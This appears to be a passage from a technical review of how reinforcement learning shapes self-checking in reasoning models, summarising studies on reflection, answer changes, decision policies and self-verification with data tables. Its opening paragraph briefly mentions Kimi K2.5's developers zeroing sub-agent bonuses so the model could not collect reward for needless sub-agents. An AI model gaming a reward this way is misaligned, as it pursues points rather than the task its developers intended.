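The training of Kimi K2.5, the successor to the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, suggests that a designed reward can be useful for part of training. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), Kimi K2.5's developers gave the model extra points for dividing work among parallel sub-agents and for getting them to finish. They reduced both bonuses to zero during training so that the model could not collect points for creating needless sub-agents. The developers have not published enough comparisons to show how much the bonuses helped.

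Some aims require a reward for more than correctness. *Parason* (2026), which aims partly to save time, rewards correct answers first, but adds points for useful parallel branches and for shortening the longest chain of tokens that the model has to write in sequence. A reward for correctness alone would give fast and slow correct solutions the same score, whatever the model's size.

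## Whether the counted reflections change the answer

Studies that disagree about which behaviours emerge have often measured different things. Some count words such as "wait" and "recheck". Others have a language model label the solutions, as Zeng and colleagues did with GPT-4o. Neither method shows whether checking turns wrong answers into right ones and leaves right answers alone. Selected transcripts, such as those in *Ring-Zero*, can show that this happens but not how often. To measure how often, researchers have to compare a model's answers before and after it checks them.

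### One solution, three measures

The following solution is invented. The question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or by 6.

> Line 1: There are 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6, so the answer is 41.  
> Line 2: The 8 multiples of 12 are in both groups, so the answer is 33.  
> Line 3: Wait, let me recheck. 100 ÷ 4 is 25 and 100 ÷ 6 is just over 16, so the answer is 33.  
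> Line 4: But does the range include 100? It does, so the answer is 33.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| The words "wait" and "but" | Two hits, in lines 3 and 4 |
| The words "recheck", "retry" and "alternatively" | One hit, in line 3 |
| Labels from a language model | Two or three checks, depending on whether line 2 counts as one |
| Effect on the answer | One correction, in line 2, and two confirmations |

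*The First Impression Problem* (2025) uses "wait" and "but" as its English reflection keywords, and Yeo and colleagues counted the other three words. Both lists miss the only line that corrected the answer and match lines that changed nothing.

Tests of whether reflections change the answer also depend on how researchers identify the first answer. *The First Impression Problem* looks for the earliest passage that contains the model's final answer. In this example, that passage is line 2, so the method would skip the wrong answer of 41 and miss the correction. To catch it, researchers have to record every answer the model proposes.

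### How often a second look changes the answer

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined whether reflections change the answer in eight reasoning models on five mathematics tests, with 3,427 solutions per model. A language model marked every line that proposed an answer, and a program checked whether the answer was right. People reviewed 426 of these proposed answers and agreed with about 94% of the markings.

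The researchers define a reflection as the text between one proposed answer and the next. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The last column below, calculated from the published averages, shows the number of wrong first answers the models corrected, minus the number of right first answers they changed to wrong ones, as a share of all wrong first answers.

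| Model | Parameters | Main training | First answer right | Final answer right | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-RL | 7 billion | RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | Distillation | 61.5% | 64.4% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8 billion | Distillation | 62.3% | 65.1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | Distillation | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% |
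| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | Distillation | 79.8% | 81.4% | 8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion | RL | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% |
| Magistral-Small-2506 | 24 billion | RL | 82.0% | 85.0% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 685 billion | RL | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% |

The gains of 1.5 to 3.5 points look small partly because most first answers were already right. They look larger as a share of errors removed, but that share does not rise steadily with model size. The largest model removed a smaller share of its errors than Qwen3-8B did. The four models trained by RL removed 11% to 17% of their errors, while three of the four distilled models removed only 7% or 8%. Qwen3-8B, the fourth distilled model, is an exception, and the models differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion.

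A separate experiment suggests that the later reflections cause these gains. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first proposed answer, it used 30% fewer tokens, but its average accuracy fell by 3.8 points, close to the 3.5 in the table. On AIME 2025 the loss was 5.8 points, so the extra text helps more on some tests than on others.

These results cover only what happens after the model has proposed a complete answer. If a model notices a wrong sum halfway through and redoes it before proposing an answer, the study counts this as a good first try. The study therefore shows that re-examining finished answers adds little, not that checking in general adds little.

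Six of the eight models proposed more answers per solution on the easier MATH-500 than on AIME 2024. Magistral, for example, averaged 9.3 on MATH-500 and 3.9 on AIME. The same model may therefore show more reflection in a study that uses easy problems than in one that uses hard problems, so counts from the two studies may not be comparable.

Kang and colleagues also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the accuracy of first answers rose by 7.7 points and the contribution of later reflection rose by 0.1 points. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the increases were 4.6 and 0.3 points. Both models had already learned by imitation to reflect, so the comparison does not show what zero RL does to a base model.

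Imitation also mainly improved first answers. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on solutions cut off after one to six proposed answers, keeping the total number of tokens equal. Training on solutions with six answers instead of one raised accuracy by about 4.1 points, of which 3.8 came from better first answers. In another experiment, they varied the share of training solutions containing a real correction from 0% to 100%. Whatever the share, the models followed a wrong answer with a right one only 4% to 6% of the time. Kang and colleagues suggest that long solutions help because they show several ways to solve the same problem.

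### Changes of approach in the middle of a solution

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for moments when a model drops one strategy and takes up another, whether or not it has proposed an answer. They trained three instruction-tuned models with GRPO and collected more than a million solutions at different stages of training. GPT-4o labelled the shifts, and its labels agreed well with those of human reviewers.

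| Model | Task | Solutions with a shift | Right without a shift | Right with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | MATH-500 | 2.7% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | MATH-500 | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | MATH-500 | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Cryptic crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Rush Hour (sliding blocks) | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

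Across all three tasks, 2.6% of the smallest model's solutions with a shift were correct, compared with 16.4% of those without. This comparison is misleading because about 83% of the shifts came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved.

The mathematics results are more informative, but they do not show that changing approach makes a model less accurate. For the smallest model, the 18-point gap shrinks to about 8 points when d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compare solutions to the same problem. More than half of the gap therefore exists because hard problems lead to both more shifts and more errors. Shifts may not cause the rest either, since a model is more likely to change approach when a solution is already going badly.

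The models also had little room to recover, because the prompt limited mathematics solutions to 750 tokens. The models in *First Try Matters* often wrote thousands. The limit may explain why DeepSeek-R1 was right in only 54% of its solutions without a shift, although a later version solved 98% of MATH-500 in Kang and colleagues' tests. The paper that used this limit also gives conflicting figures for how often R1 changed approach, at most 0.25% in the text and 4.96% in a table.

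Shifts did not become more useful as training went on, but the training raised accuracy in mathematics by only 4 to 8 points. The prompt told the models to go back over their work if they spotted an error, so some of the shifts may have been a response to that instruction.

In a further experiment, the researchers made the smallest model reconsider every answer by adding a sentence that began "Wait, we need to reconsider". Its accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second pass corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right answers wrong, which was 23% of each group. Accuracy rose because the model had started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At those rates, reconsidering would lower the score of any model that started above about 51%.

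### Producing an answer and deciding whether to keep it

A model that reconsiders needs to be able to tell which answers are worth keeping. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, treat this as a separate skill. In their account, a sampling policy writes an attempt with an answer, and a decision policy then either stops or tries again. The same network does both, and the division only serves the analysis. Three probabilities describe the model:

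- *p*_s is the chance that an attempt gives the right answer.
- *p*_C is the chance that the model stops after a right answer.
- *p*_W is the chance that it tries again after a wrong one.

If these stay the same from one attempt to the next, the final accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{p_s\,p_C}{1-\big[p_s(1-p_C)+(1-p_s)\,p_W\big]}$$

where the square bracket is the chance of another attempt. A few invented values show what matters:

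| Attempt is right | Stops after a right answer | Retries after a wrong answer | Final accuracy | Average number of retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 20% | 0 |
| 20% | 100% | 50% | 33% | 0.67 |
| 20% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 1 |
| 80% | 100% | 50% | 89% | 0.11 |

The model in the third row retries more than any other, but this doesn't improve its accuracy because it rejects right and wrong answers equally often. A keyword count would rank it as the most reflective of the four.

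Zhao, Zhang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning, unlike imitation, trains the model's decision to stop or retry. Under an outcome reward, the model gets no reward if it stops at a wrong answer, but it does if it retries and succeeds. The advantage of the whole solution applies equally to the attempts and to these decisions. Imitation only teaches the model to reproduce the example, including any sentences that announce a retry, whether or not its own answer is right.

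Their formal argument is that a KL penalty adds one term per token, so an attempt of several hundred tokens counts for far more than the decision that follows it. They argue that imitation works in much the same way. This part is less convincing, because the reinforcement learning update also contains one term per token. A simpler explanation is that reinforcement learning trains the model on the results of its own decisions, whereas imitation trains it to copy someone else's.

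One of their worked examples also shows a weakness in the reward. A model answers 54 to 7 × 8, tries again and answers 56. Rewarding this solution makes both the retry and the decision to stop after 56 more likely. But in their calculation, it also makes the model slightly less likely to answer correctly on any one attempt, because the rewarded solution contains a mistake. Training has to average over many solutions to separate the mistake from the correction.

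The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 20,000 problems that multiply a four-digit number by a five-digit number. The table shows accuracy on 100 test problems of each kind, all of which multiply a three-digit number by another number.

| Training | 3 digits | 5 digits | 6 digits | 7 digits | 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 5% | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| Imitation of solutions without retries | 75% | 6% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
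| Imitation of solutions with retries | 96% | 94% | 49% | 4% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 98% | 92% | 90% | 72% | 34% |

A model trained to imitate retries did as well as one trained by reinforcement learning until the numbers reached six digits. Both models almost always stopped after a right answer. On the harder problems, though, the imitation model hardly ever rejected a wrong answer, while the reinforcement learning model still rejected 40% to 60% of its wrong ones. This is good evidence that the reinforcement learning model's checks worked.

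Zhao, Zhang and colleagues' claim that better decisions were the main reason for its advantage is less clearly supported. On nine-digit problems, slightly under 20% of its first attempts were right, while the imitation model's final accuracy was 0%, so first attempts account for about half of the 34-point gap. The researchers also identified retries by phrases such as "Let me recompute", so they would have missed any retry the model didn't announce.

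The paper cites 2024 studies that found self-correction in fine-tuned models to be largely illusory, and *First Try Matters* as newer support. But in *First Try Matters*, Kang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning also mainly improved first answers. The two results may differ because Kang and colleagues' models had learned to reflect before reinforcement learning began. In multiplication, better decisions gave no visible advantage until the problems were much harder than those in training. The multiplication study tested only one model size, so it cannot show whether a smaller model would learn to make the same decisions.

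### Checking in transformers with a few million parameters

Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, compared much smaller models, with 1, 4 and 16 million parameters. They trained the models from scratch to multiply whole numbers and solve Sudoku puzzles, without any natural language. The model labels each step as right or wrong, and if the label is "wrong", a program discards the step and the model tries again. The check therefore always determines whether a step is kept, whereas a language model can write "let me check" and carry on regardless.

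Two kinds of error matter here, accepting a wrong step and rejecting a right one. Let *e*₊ and *e*₋ be their rates. With unlimited attempts, Yu and colleagues prove that checking raises accuracy as long as *e*₊ + *e*₋ is below 1, which only requires the model to judge better than chance. If a proposed step is right with probability μ, a correct solution with *n* steps needs an average of

$$\bar T=\frac{n}{(1-\mu)\,e_{+}+\mu\,(1-e_{-})}$$

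attempts at a step. Take a problem with ten steps, each right 80% of the time, and let the model accept 10% of wrong steps:

| Checking | Solved with unlimited attempts | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 10 |
| Rejects 10% of right steps | 76% | 13.5 |
| Rejects 40% of right steps | 66% | 20 |

Even poor checks help in theory, but they make solutions much longer. Training limits the number of attempts, so a model that rejects too many correct steps runs out of attempts before reaching an answer.

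Yu and colleagues tested how errors in checking affect how often a model checks its steps. They trained the model with 4 million parameters using GRPO and an outcome reward, and let it choose whether to check each multiplication step. They replaced the model's own labels with ones whose error rates they controlled. In both runs, the labels accepted 10% of wrong steps. The model came to check 59.8% of its steps when the labels rejected 10% of right steps, but stopped checking altogether when they rejected 40%.

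The two runs had the same model size, earlier training and reward, and differed only in the quality of the checks. That difference determined whether the reward strengthened the habit of checking or removed it. This is the most direct evidence for the idea illustrated at the beginning, that an outcome reward favours checking only where it improves the answer.

### Do larger models judge their own work better?

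The generation–verification gap is the difference between how well a model produces right answers and how well it recognises them. If larger models recognise errors more reliably, the same reward could encourage checking in a large model and discourage it in a small one. Yu and colleagues' larger models tended to recognise errors more reliably on the harder multiplication problems within their training range. The figures below were measured before reinforcement learning, in models that gave each step a single label.

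| Parameters | Right steps rejected | Wrong steps accepted | Accuracy without retries | Accuracy with retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 37.6% | 3.8% | 52.7% | 44.6% |
| 4 million | 23.6% | 2.4% | 56.9% | 62.2% |
| 16 million | 13.9% | 1.4% | 65.2% | 76.7% |

Checking lowered the smallest model's accuracy and raised that of the other two. According to the theory, even the smallest model should have gained, since its error rates add up to much less than 1. But the theory assumes unlimited attempts, each as likely to succeed as the last, while a real model often repeats the same mistake.

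When checking was optional, reinforcement learning with GRPO made it much more common in the models with 4 and 16 million parameters, but had little effect on the one with 1 million. In the 4-million-parameter model, checking became more common at a sampling temperature of 1.25 but stayed rare at 1. Yu and colleagues attribute both results to exploration, because a second attempt is only worth making if it may turn out differently.

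Larger models did not always do better in these experiments. When the models labelled each part of a step separately, they rejected 6.9%, 25.1% and 7.0% of correct steps, from smallest to largest, which shows no trend. When they gave each step a single label, the order reversed on multiplication problems longer than those in training, with the largest model rejecting 86% of its correct steps and the smallest 33%.

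Yu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly exchanged one kind of judging error for another, as the models rejected fewer right steps but accepted more wrong ones. With single labels, the 4-million-parameter model's rejection of right steps fell from 23.6% to 1.8%, while its acceptance of wrong steps rose from 2.4% to 55.5%. Its accuracy with retries still rose from 62.2% to 77.0%, partly because it proposed more right steps. In the 16-million-parameter model, rejection of right steps fell from 13.9% to 1.1%, while acceptance of wrong steps rose only from 1.4% to 9.3%. Both models still solved fewer than 3% of problems longer than those in training.

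The evidence on whether larger language models are better at judging solutions is mixed. In Chen, Wang and colleagues' study, larger Qwen2.5 models were better at judging another model's solutions, but the eight models in *First Try Matters* show no trend with size in how many of their own errors they corrected. Judging its own work may be harder for a model, because the faulty step that produced a wrong answer can also lead the model to approve it.
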